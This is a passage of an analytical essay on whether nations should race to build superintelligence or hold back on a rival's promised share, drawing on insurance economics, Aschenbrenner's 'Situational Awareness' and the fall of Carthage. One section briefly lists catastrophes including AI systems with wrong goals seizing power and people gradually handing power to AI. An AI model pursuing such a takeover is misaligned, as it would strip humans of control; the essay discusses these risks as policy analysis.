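The winner may see a defeated racer as an enemy that tried to dominate it and could try again. It would then have reason to dismantle the loser's laboratories and keep its government under close control. An abstainer poses less of a threat, so the winner can leave it alone at little risk, even if it keeps the promised share for itself. Racing also uses up money that the abstainer can spend on other things, and it makes sabotage or a preventive attack more likely before anyone has won.

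The abstainer's worst case also depends on how long it holds back. A country that slows down by a few months before discovering a breach may be nearly as capable as one that never slowed, but one that closes its programme and lets its specialists leave could take years to recover. Each year of restraint is likely to widen the gap between the abstainer's worst case and the racer's, so the same promise may need to be more reliable in its fifth year than in its first.

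Nobody has lost a race of this kind, so there are no past examples from which to estimate either worst case. But economists have studied a more ordinary choice with the same structure.

### Insurance that may not pay

Insurance usually appeals most to the most risk-averse people. *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1987) examines what happens if the insurer might not pay. An insurer can go bankrupt, dispute whether the policy covers a loss, or point to a condition such as a waiting period. The buyer is then out both the loss and the premium, and is worse off than someone who suffered the same loss without buying a policy.

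In their model, a buyer chooses what fraction of a possible loss to insure. More cover leaves the buyer better off if the insurer pays and worse off if it doesn't. A more cautious buyer gives more weight to both effects, so greater caution can lead to more cover or less.

They illustrate this with a buyer who has wealth of 3.43, a 20% chance of losing 1.43, and exponential utility with a coefficient of risk aversion between 0.5 and 4.5. The premium is 30% above the expected payout. If the insurer always pays, the cover the buyer chooses rises steadily with risk aversion, from 52% of the loss to 95%.

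Schlesinger and Schulenburg then suppose that the chance of an unpaid loss is 0.02, so the insurer fails to pay for one loss in ten. As risk aversion increases, the chosen cover now rises to about 77% at a risk aversion of 1.75 and then declines. By their equations, it is about 52% at a risk aversion of 4.5, close to where it began. At the peak the premium is about 0.26, so a buyer whose claim fails ends with 1.74, while an uninsured person with the same loss ends with 2.00.

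The effect disappears if the insurer returns the premium whenever it refuses a claim. Schlesinger and Schulenburg took this "money back guarantee" from life insurance contracts that refund the premium if the policy excludes the cause of death. With a refund, a buyer whose claim fails is as well off as someone who never bought insurance. More cautious buyers then choose more cover when the premium is above the fair price, and everyone buys full cover at the fair price. A similar clause in an AI deal would let the abstainer recover the capability it gave up, making the worst cases equal again.

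Schlesinger and Schulenburg warned against making too much of the decline in cover. It appeared only at levels of risk aversion much higher than economists thought realistic, and the chances of non-payment in the example also seemed too high. They could not construct an example with more realistic numbers and did not expect to see the pattern often in practice.

Their warning applies less strongly to an AI race. A 10% chance of non-payment is high for a strictly regulated insurer, but a government could easily think a victorious rival more than 10% likely to betray it. The required risk aversion also depends on how much worse off a broken promise leaves the party that relied on it. In the insurance example, non-payment leaves the buyer with 13% less than an uninsured person who suffers the same loss. In the example with floors of 10 and 1, betrayal leaves the abstainer with 90% less than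 a defeated racer, so the break-even q starts to rise at a g of only 0.83, below the logarithmic case. With a gap of 10% between the floors, the effect is again small for moderately cautious parties.

### How much trust an insurance buyer needs

The buyer in that example can choose any level of cover. In *The demand for insurance under limited trust*, Dercon, Gunning and Zeitlin (2018) studied policies that cover a loss fully or not at all, which is closer to a choice between racing and holding back. They define trust as the buyer's estimate of the chance that the insurer will pay after a loss, and they calculate the minimum trust at which buying is worthwhile. This minimum is the same kind of quantity as the break-even q.

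In their numerical example a person with 100 units has an even chance of losing 50 and can insure against the loss for 25, the fair price if the insurer always pays. By their formula, a person indifferent to risk must trust the insurer completely. The minimum trust falls to about 0.89 at a relative risk aversion of 1 and 0.875 at 2, and then rises to 0.90 at 3 and 0.96 at 5. Dercon and colleagues prove that the rise at high levels of risk aversion is general for this family of utility functions, provided the premium is no higher than the fair price. (One sentence in their paper describes people with intermediate risk aversion as the ones who refuse, but the formula implies that they are the ones who buy.)

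Dercon and colleagues tested the model by offering health insurance to tea farmers in Kenya at randomly varied premiums. Before the sale, the farmers played one game that measured their trust and another that measured their attitude to risk. Farmers who were less trusting or more averse to risk bought less insurance. The model, fitted to these choices, implied that farmers put the chance of payment at only 0.24 to 0.47. That estimate depends on the model being right, since nobody asked the farmers for these probabilities.

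Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, extended the argument to insurance that pays according to a measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station, instead of the buyer's own losses. Such insurance is cheap to run because nobody has to inspect a farm. But a farmer can lose a crop to pests or a local dry spell while the station records good rain, a mismatch Clarke calls basis risk.

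An infinitely cautious buyer, who looks only at the worst outcome, would buy full cover from an insurer that always pays, but no index insurance at any positive premium, because the buyer could lose both the crop and the premium and receive no payout. Clarke (2016), the journal version of the paper, reports the same result.

At lower levels of caution, demand depends on the price. If the premium is higher than the expected payout, a buyer indifferent to risk also buys nothing, and only moderately cautious buyers want cover. If the premium is lower than the expected payout, a buyer indifferent to risk wants as much cover as possible, and demand can fall as caution increases. The underdog with a 10% chance of winning is like a buyer of underpriced insurance. Holding back is so much better on average than racing that an underdog indifferent to risk accepts it even when trust is low. Beyond a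 moderate level, more caution only makes the underdog less willing to hold back.

Clarke used this to question some researchers' view that poor farmers avoided rainfall insurance because they misunderstood it or lacked cash. Researchers had been puzzled that few farmers bought it and that the most cautious seemed especially reluctant. Using records of maize yields and weather from one developing country, Clarke concluded that no risk-averse farmer should buy if the price was more than 1.75 times the expected payout. An earlier study of unsubsidised policies in India had found that all cost at least that much.

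### A trial with Indian farmers

Hill, Robles and Ceballos (2013), in *Demand for Weather Hedges in India*, tested Clarke's predictions in Madhya Pradesh. In 72 villages randomly selected from 110, an insurance company offered policies against too little or too much rain. The researchers varied the price by giving households there discount vouchers worth roughly 15% to 60% of the cheapest policy. They also installed three new weather stations at randomly chosen sites, which brought the station used to calculate payouts about 6 kilometres closer for the households assigned to them. A nearer station's readings better match the rain on a farmer's own fields, which makes the policy more reliable.

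Only 6.8% of the sampled farming households bought the insurance in 2011, and 4.0% in 2012. A 10% price cut raised the share of buyers in 2011 by about 1.3 percentage points, which is large relative to 6.8%. Demand also fell by about 20% for each doubling of distance from the station, or by 18% according to Hill, Robles and Ceballos (2016) in *Demand for a Simple Weather Insurance Product in India*. The effect of distance is less certain than that of price because it was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

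To measure caution, the researchers asked farmers to choose between hypothetical lotteries. Demand first rose and then fell as caution increased, as Clarke had predicted for overpriced policies. Where a large discount made a policy cheaper than its expected payout, demand mostly fell with caution, apart from a kink among the least cautious farmers that the theory did not predict. But the differences in demand between levels of caution were not statistically significant. Only about 150 of the 2,183 sampled households bought insurance in 2011, so the trial had little power to detect a curve of this shape.

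The abstract of the 2016 article states that demand first rises and then falls as risk aversion increases, without mentioning this. Ceballos's 2017 dissertation, *Demand and Design Considerations for Smallholder Farmers' Weather Index Insurance Products*, which includes a chapter with the same title as the article, again reports no significant difference in demand across levels of risk aversion. The trial is therefore good evidence that people buy less protection when it costs more, moderately good evidence that they buy less when it is less reliable, and only weak evidence that the most cautious people avoid it.

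Hill and colleagues also found that farmers who bought insurance in 2011 and received a payout were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy again in 2012. Buying a policy without receiving a payout made no clear difference. Only 14 households had received a payout, but the result fits the idea that people trust a promise more after someone has kept it.

### Capability as the premium

Holding back in an AI deal is like buying insurance, and the premium is the capability that a party gives up. The party gives it up before it knows whether the winner will honour the promise, and doesn't get it back if the winner breaks it. In the example with floors of 10 and 1, a defeated racer is like an uninsured person who has suffered a loss, and a cheated abstainer is like an insured person whose claim has failed. The 9-unit difference between them is the lost premium. Like unreliable insurance, holding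 back makes a bad outcome less likely if q is greater than p, but makes it worse when it happens.

A country that stops building AI risks much more than someone who buys insurance. The insurance premium is usually small compared with the possible loss, while the country might give up most of its ability to protect itself. It also gives up its chance of total victory, which has no counterpart in insurance. And stopping makes its rival's victory more likely, whereas buying insurance against rain doesn't make rain more likely.

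The models of Schlesinger and Schulenburg and of Clarke also fix the chance of non-payment in advance. Biffis and Millossovich (2012), in *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk*, instead let it depend on the contract. Their insurer defaults when its capital and the premium together are too small to pay what it owes, so promising more cover makes default more likely. Default can also come when the buyer is already poor for other reasons, such as a catastrophe that has damaged the whole economy. In several of their cases the best contract insures medium-sized losses and leaves much of the largest losses uncovered. An abstainer is in a similar position because it is weakest when it most depends on the winner's promise.

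Even in this model the insurer fails to pay only because it can't. A country that had won an AI race could easily afford the promised share and might still decide to keep it. A buyer who pays Biffis and Millossovich's insurer a higher premium also adds to its assets, which by itself makes default less likely. An abstainer that gives up more capability may make the winner richer and better able to pay, but it also loses some of its power to make the winner pay.

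## The "nothing to lose" argument for racing

A party that doubts it could make the winner hand over the promised share may see no point in holding back. It would become subordinate to the winner if it raced and lost, but also if it held back and the winner kept everything. Racing at least gives it a chance of winning, so it seems to have nothing to lose.

Much of the material for this argument comes from *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence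 could be just as decisive, and that if America and its allies fail to win the race, "we risk it all".

He doesn't expect a treaty to help. Governments that took AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind forever, so each would have a strong reason to cheat and would fear that the others were already cheating. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms reductions of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. In a world without nuclear weapons, the first country to rebuild them could threaten everyone else, and he thinks a halt to AI development would be unstable for the same reason.

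Aschenbrenner writes about safety treaties and never uses the phrase "nothing to lose". Applied to a promised share, the strongest version of the argument has three premises:

1. A betrayed abstainer ends up no better off than a defeated racer.
2. Holding back is at least as likely as racing to end in subordination.
3. Racing cannot lead to anything worse than a betrayed abstainer's position.

If all three premises are true, and winning is worth at least as much as the promised share, racing is better for every party, however cautious. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

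Supporters of racing rarely state the argument's premises. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the general view to several American sources. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win, and an essay on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's website names Chinese dominance as the greatest single risk of AI. Such statements stress how bad losing would be, with little about how the alternative to racing might turn out.

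### The chance of receiving the share

A party can lose by racing even if its worst case is the same when it holds back. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning and thinks the winner's promise is 50% reliable. With the 10,000-unit payoffs, a floor of 1 unit for everyone and logarithmic utility, it values holding back at 71 units and racing at 2.5. Either choice could end in subordination, but the probability is 90% if it races and 50% if it holds back. By racing, the party gives up a chance of the share that was worth seven times what it holds today.

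Aschenbrenner doesn't quite make this mistake. He allows that a Chinese government with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone, but argues that the record of similar dictatorships makes it unwise to count on this. That is a reason to think q is low, but the premise is about whether q is lower than p, and he never compares the two.

The "nothing to lose" argument works best for the party that is ahead, because that party needs a much more reliable promise of a share to hold back than the party behind does. Aschenbrenner makes his case on behalf of the United States, which he thinks could keep a lead of perhaps two years if it secured its laboratories against Chinese spies.

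His plan for the end of the race also depends on China rejecting the argument. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepts safety rules and limits on who may build superintelligence. He expects China to agree because it will know it cannot win. With equal floors, this is a reasonable prediction, because a party with logarithmic utility and a 1% chance of winning should accept a promise that is only 1.1% reliable.

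The prediction is weaker if China would keep 10 units if it raced and lost, but only 1 if it disarmed and the United States then broke its promise. The promise would need to be about 28% reliable for a Chinese government with logarithmic utility to accept it, and far more reliable for a more cautious one. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it, which would give China a reason to doubt the offer.

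Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States, which makes victory less valuable to American citizens. Suppose the United States has an even chance of winning, and one victory in five leaves its citizens as badly off as defeat would. Their chance of a good outcome from racing is then 40%. With logarithmic utility, a promise from the rival that was 45% reliable would be better for them than racing, but worse for the leader who hoped to take power.

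### Whether losers and abstainers fare alike

The "nothing to lose" argument rests on the premise that a country that holds back and is denied its promised share ends up no better off than one that races and loses. This is false if the winner treats its former competitors more harshly than countries that held back. Otherwise it is true, and the gap between the two outcomes depends on how complete the winner's lead is.

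Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a sufficient lead could defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a strong reply from the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and that defenders could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect their systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not then safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

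If Fearon is right, a nuclear power owes its safety mainly to its missiles and submarines, which it keeps whether or not it builds advanced AI. Its floor would be similar whether it raced or abstained, and far above 1 unit either way. That would remove the main reason for a very cautious nuclear power to race, which was that racing left it better protected if it lost. This would not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

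Nobody can test in advance who is right, and governments act on what they believe. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a country to attack its rival preventively, even if a disarming strike were impossible. Racing could therefore be dangerous even if losing the race would not be.

### Outcomes worse than subordination

The premise that racing leads to nothing worse is the weakest of the three, and Aschenbrenner's own essay contains much of the evidence against it. He warns that a close race could bring the world to the brink of self-destruction. Each side would have only a short time to disable its rival's computers before the rival pulled permanently ahead, so both would have a strong incentive to strike first.

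*Against racing to AGI* lists five possible catastrophes, each meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, or people controlling obedient systems could misuse them. A country could start a war to stop its rival from building AGI. Rapid changes could wear down one institution after another until society collapsed, or competition could push people to gradually hand power to AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one is rarely a reason to dismiss the others. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the danger of systems with the wrong goals seizing power.

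A catastrophe of this kind can make holding back the better choice. Suppose a party has an even chance of winning, the promise is only 40% reliable and everyone has a floor of 1 unit, so that the other premises hold and racing is better. Now suppose that racing also risks a catastrophe that leaves the party with a thousandth of a unit, while holding back avoids it. The party should then hold back if the risk is above about 10% with logarithmic utility, or above one in 10,000 at g = 2. The most cautious parties are therefore the first to stop, whereas without the catastrophe racing was better however cautious a party was.

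Supporters of racing have two replies. The simpler is that the risk is small, or that racing doesn't increase it. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection edited by RAND and Perry World House, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. A fast and open race might shorten that period and make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but racing gives both sides a reason for secrecy.

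The other reply is that the catastrophe could happen whoever races. If a rival will build superintelligence recklessly on its own, a country that holds back runs the same risk and merely loses its chance of winning. This is a good objection to the calculation above, which assumed that holding back would remove the danger. The decision then depends on how much risk a party's own racing adds. If the rival's solo race carries a 10% risk, a party with logarithmic utility should join in as long as the combined risk stays below about 19%. A more cautious party, with g = 2, should join only if doing so adds less than about one in 10,000 to the risk.

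Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that racing can reduce the risk. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it checking that its systems were safe, whereas one with a two-month lead could not. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

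Some people accept the danger and race anyway because they consider subordination as bad as death. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. For someone who ranks the outcomes this way, extinction is no worse than subordination, so the premise that they have nothing to lose by racing holds. But an official who acted on this ranking would be making that judgement for everyone, including people in countries that were not in the race.

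### Whether the rival will race anyway

The claim that a rival will race regardless is central to the case for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out to answer. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most of what an actor does about advanced AI. They say the case for it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and a rival is racing or probably will.

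Another argument for racing is that speed helps safety, because researchers may need highly capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, before they can learn to make such systems safe. But if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a country would have to race hard for years and then be willing to slow down just as its lead became most valuable.

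Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the dispute as payoffs, of which only the order matters. In their version of the pro-racing view, a country gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither side does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it does better by racing whatever the rival chooses. They then make three changes:

- They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks.
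- They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage might never materialise.
- They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own.

With the revised numbers, a country does best to hold back if its rival does. But if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so the numbers don't defeat the argument for a country that is sure its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, a possibility their numbers don't reflect. The numbers also leave out any promised share. A winner's promise with some chance of being kept would raise the payoff for holding back against a racing rival above 0, and a reliable enough promise would raise it above 1.

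Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race. A country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so believing that a race is inevitable can help start one. In 2025 they saw little government spending on the most advanced AI and noted that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. A year later, Rendall and colleagues observed that Washington had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government fully committed to winning would probably not do that.

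This evidence makes it less likely that a rival is already racing, but it can't rule out a secret programme, the case that worries Aschenbrenner most. A country that holds back can still threaten sabotage or sanctions if its rival breaks out, though both sides of the debate tend to speak as if the only alternative to racing were unprotected restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend looking into both measures.

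### Gambling for resurrection

Some leaders do have little left to lose, and they take risks for a different reason. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied how citizens can keep leaders from starting foolish wars when the leaders are much better informed. Citizens can't easily tell whether a decision was wise at the time, so they judge it by the result and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end. Peace would mean losing office, while fighting on might bring a lucky victory.

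Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that this can happen even if citizens know everything the leader knows. In their model, the outcome of a conflict lies between 0 and 1, and the better it is, the more likely each member of the group that keeps the leader in power is to support the leader. The leader cares only about staying in office, which takes a majority. The leader's utility is

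u(x) = Φ[√n × (s(x) − 1/2)]

where x is the outcome, n is the number of people in the group, s(x) is the chance that each one supports the leader, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the expression into a probability. The curve is S-shaped. A small improvement matters little to a leader who is sure to fall or sure to survive, and a great deal to one who is close to the line. Leaders facing a bad outcome therefore seek risk, and those facing a good one avoid it.

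The effect can be large. With 200 people in the group and s(x) = x, a leader who settles for an outcome of 0.4 stays in office about 8% of the time. If the leader instead gambles on a 30% chance of 0.6 and a 70% chance of 0, the country's average outcome falls from 0.4 to 0.18, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to about 28%. The leader has little reason to care about the difference between 0.4 and 0, because they are almost as likely to lose office at 0.4 as at 0.

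Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany. By the end of 1916 its leaders badly needed a peace good enough to keep them in power, so they began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and Germany lost.

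A government deciding whether to race in AI may feel a similar pull. Signing a deal to give up the race could end a president's career even if the deal were good for the country, and losing the race would do that career no more harm. The president might then sincerely say that there is nothing to lose, but this would be true only of the presidency. The "nothing to lose" argument is about the whole country, which still has 10 units and, because its utility is concave, would be much worse off without them.

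The two cases come closest when one side is about to lose the race. Suppose a country is certain to fall to 1 unit unless it attacks its rival's data centres. Success would restore its present 10 units, and failure would start a war that left it with a thousandth of a unit. With logarithmic utility, it should attack only if success is more than 75% likely. A leader who will lose office unless the attack succeeds should attack at any odds. Aschenbrenner expects a losing China to consider "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, which is one reason he wants to offer it a deal before it is desperate.

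### Carthage in 149 BC

The last war between Rome and Carthage is the hardest historical example for anyone who recommends restraint. Rome had already beaten Carthage twice, and the peace of 201 BC left the city only ten warships and barred it from fighting without Roman consent. Fifty years later Carthage fought its neighbour Numidia anyway, and Rome sent an army. Most of what historians know about the next few months comes from the Greek writers Polybius, who lived through the war, and Appian, who wrote about three centuries later.

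When Carthage surrendered, the Roman Senate promised that the Carthaginians would keep their freedom, laws, land and property if they sent 300 hostages from leading families and obeyed the consuls, who commanded the army. They sent the hostages. The consuls then demanded the city's weapons, and Carthage handed over about 200,000 sets of arms and 2,000 catapults. After receiving them, the consuls announced that Rome would destroy the city and that the Carthaginians must settle at least ten miles from the sea. The Senate's promise had not mentioned the city. The Carthaginians refused to leave, made new weapons and held out for three years. In 146 BC Roman soldiers stormed and burned the city, and Rome sold the survivors into slavery.

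Carthage's destruction looks like strong support for the claim that holding back was at least as likely to end in ruin, but the decision to send the hostages may still have been reasonable. According to Appian, the Senate had secretly told the consuls not to stop until Carthage was destroyed, so the promise, as the Carthaginians understood it, was worthless when Rome made it. The Carthaginians had no way of knowing that. Rome had left their city standing for half a century after its previous surrender, and neighbouring Utica had just submitted to Rome and would end the war with more territory. Carthage also had very little chance of beating Rome, and for a party so unlikely to win, even a doubtful promise can be the better gamble.

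The example is less clear about whether a betrayed abstainer ends up no better off than a defeated fighter. After handing over its arms, Carthage could still have moved inland. Its people would have lost their homes, their harbour and most of their trade, but under the consuls' terms they would have remained free, whereas those who fought and survived became slaves. However, the consuls had just taken the city's weapons under false pretences, and a disarmed people in open country could not have stopped them from breaking their word again. Disarmament also weakened the final defence. The city lasted three years with improvised weapons, and with its 2,000 catapults it might have lasted longer, perhaps long enough to get better terms.

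The Carthaginians went to war believing that Rome had left them nothing worth keeping and that fighting could lead to nothing worse. But the order to move inland had left them their lives and their freedom, and they lost one or the other in the war. Fighting was a mistake if Rome would have let them live in peace inland, but it may not have been if Rome would have enslaved them later anyway.

When Carthage surrendered its arms, it had no prospect of overtaking Rome, whereas the United States or China would be giving up a real chance of coming first in an AI race. The country with the better chance would need a much more reliable promise than Carthage did. A country far behind would be in a position more like Carthage's, but it could avoid the worst of the city's mistake by keeping some means of defending itself until it had received something in return.

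The Carthaginians' choice to fight is hard to explain by what they stood to keep. They gave up a poor but possibly tolerable life for a very small chance of saving their city. Appian describes crowds attacking the senators who had advised sending the hostages and weapons, and stoning the envoys who brought the news.

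## Attitudes to risk that concave utility leaves out

The Carthaginians may have chosen to fight more out of anger at an enemy that had just tricked them than from weighing what they could keep. The calculations so far leave out anger. They assume that a party knows p and q exactly, gives a 1% risk exactly 1% weight, and finds a loss equally bad however it comes about. They also assume that it judges an outcome by what it ends up holding rather than by what it has gained or given up. People often depart from each of these assumptions, which can change the choice between racing and holding back even when the stakes and odds stay the same.

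### Ranges instead of exact chances

A government would struggle to defend a single figure for its chance of winning, or for the chance that a victorious rival would keep its word. Its analysts might say only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.4 and 0.9. Economists call this ambiguity, and call people who prefer known odds to unknown ones ambiguity-averse. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour pays. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both preferences, because anyone who thinks red has less than a 50% chance must think black has more.

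Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. The party considers a whole set C of probability distributions. For each option it works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest result:

Value of an option = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility under P

It then chooses the option with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if following this rule. One condition is that a party indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. With the unknown urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to back gives a 50% chance of winning, no matter what the urn contains.

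With logarithmic utility and a floor of 1 unit for everyone, racing has an expected utility of 4p, which ranges from 1.20 to 2.40, and holding back has one of 3.70q, which ranges from 1.48 to 3.33. Under the rule, holding back is better because its worst case is 1.48, compared with 1.20 for racing. Converted back to units, these worst cases are about 30 for holding back and 16 for racing.

In this case, a party that used the midpoints of the ranges would also hold back. But suppose the analysts are less sure of the rival and put q between 0.2 and 0.9. At the midpoints, holding back is worth 108 units and racing 63, so a party that ignored the ambiguity would still hold back. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the worst value of holding back falls to 0.74, or about 5 units, so the party races. It holds back only if the bottom of q's range is above about 0.324, which is 1.081 times the bottom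 of p's range.

The maximin rule that Harsanyi criticised ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule instead ranks them by expected utility under the worst probabilities the party considers possible, so a one-in-a-million chance of betrayal barely matters if the party is sure the chance is no higher. The two rules agree only when the party cannot rule out any probability.

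An ambiguity-averse party prefers the option whose odds it knows better. That will often be racing, since a government can compare its chips, models and researchers with its rival's, whereas q depends on what a future winner will want in a situation nobody has experienced. But the party also knows little about the dangers of the race itself. Suppose racing carries a risk of a catastrophe that leaves the party with a thousandth of a unit, and that risk could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. The worst-case value of racing then falls to 0.57, and the party holds back even with q as low as 0.2.

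### Doubts about an insurer's reliability

Unreliable insurance, used earlier to show how caution can make a promise less attractive, also shows the effect of ambiguity. Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, modelled a buyer who isn't sure how likely the insurer is to pay but whose estimate is right on average. This uncertainty doesn't affect a buyer who maximises expected utility, because only the average matters to them. An ambiguity-averse buyer gives extra weight to the scenarios in which the insurer is unreliable, and so buys less cover.

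In this model, greater ambiguity aversion always lowers demand for insurance, whereas greater risk aversion could raise or lower it. The result is less clear if the buyer is also unsure how likely the loss is, which is closer to the position of a party in a race. The abstract of the published version, *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, notes that buyers may demand more or less insurance as uncertainty widens, depending on their preferences.

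Biener, Landmann and Santana, in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, measured the effect in a large experiment. Adding a risk that the insurer would not pay cut demand for insurance by 17.1 percentage points, and adding uncertainty about that risk cut it by 14.5 points. The most risk-averse and ambiguity-averse participants reacted most strongly. But Biener and colleagues note that pessimism could also explain the results. Participants who expected the insurer to be unreliable would have a low q, and expected utility alone would then explain why they bought less.

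Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend as a reason than the other attitudes in this section. Nobody has won an AI race, so there is no more evidence for 0.55, chosen as the middle of a range, than for 0.3. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.4 and 0.9, holding back is subjectively rational, but neither choice is objectively rational, because racing is better at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 and holding back is better at p = 0.3 and q = 0.9.

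However, the rule makes a party's decision depend on the most pessimistic figure its analysts will include. An adviser who wanted to race could get that result just by lowering the bottom of the range for q from 0.4 to 0.3. Peter and Ying also consider a milder version, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With q between 0.2 and 0.9, the party races under this version only if it puts more than about two-thirds of the weight on the worst case.

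Ambiguity aversion probably carries over to organisations. Peter and Ying cite surveys that found it among business owners and managers, and military planners often prepare for the worst a rival might do. But planners who apply this caution to a rival's promises and not to the dangers of their own programme will be biased towards racing.

### Small chances of default

People also dislike small risks of non-payment when they know the exact odds. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full insurance. If there was a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire, the median fell to $500, which is less than the policy's expected payout. For a house worth twice as much, the medians were $1,300 and $900. In another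 survey, 144 students wanted 30% off car insurance to accept the same 1% risk, and 75 professional money managers wanted 25% off insurance for an international investment.

Expected utility predicts a discount of about 1%. A student with logarithmic utility who would pay $700 for the reliable policy should pay about $693 for the unreliable one. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 concave utility functions, some of them extremely risk-averse, and none gave a discount above 1.4%. In a survey of 57 MBA students, the median offer was 95% of the price of full insurance for a policy that always paid 99% of a claim, but only 50% for a policy that paid the whole claim 99% of the time, so reluctance to accept incomplete cover does not fully explain the discount.

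Wakker and colleagues explain the results with prospect theory, an account of how people actually make risky choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory people do not multiply each outcome by its probability. They use a decision weight, which is too high for unlikely events. One formula that fits the data is

w(x) = exp[−(−ln x)^0.65]

where x is the probability. It gives a 1-in-200 fire a weight of about 5.2%. It gives a fire that the insurer fails to pay for, which is a 1-in-20,000 event, a weight of about 1.2%. Unpaid fires then make up 23% of the weight that the buyer gives to fires, although they are only 1% of fires, so the buyer wants a discount of about 23%.

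In an AI race, the same formula raises the weight of a small risk of betrayal, but it also changes the weight of the racer's chance of losing. The next table applies the formula to the chance of each option's worst outcome.

| Case | Break-even q without weighting | Break-even q with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Both floors 1, logarithmic utility, p = 0.5 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| Both floors 1, logarithmic utility, p = 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.964 |
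| Racer's floor 10, abstainer's 1, logarithmic utility, p = 0.5 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Racer's floor 10, abstainer's 1, g = 2, p = 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.997 |

When the floors are equal, the weighting makes little difference. It makes a 90% favourite slightly more willing to hold back, because the favourite also overweights its own small chance of defeat. When a defeated racer would keep more than a cheated abstainer, the weighting favours racing. At g = 2, it cuts the risk of betrayal the party will accept from 5% to about 0.3%.

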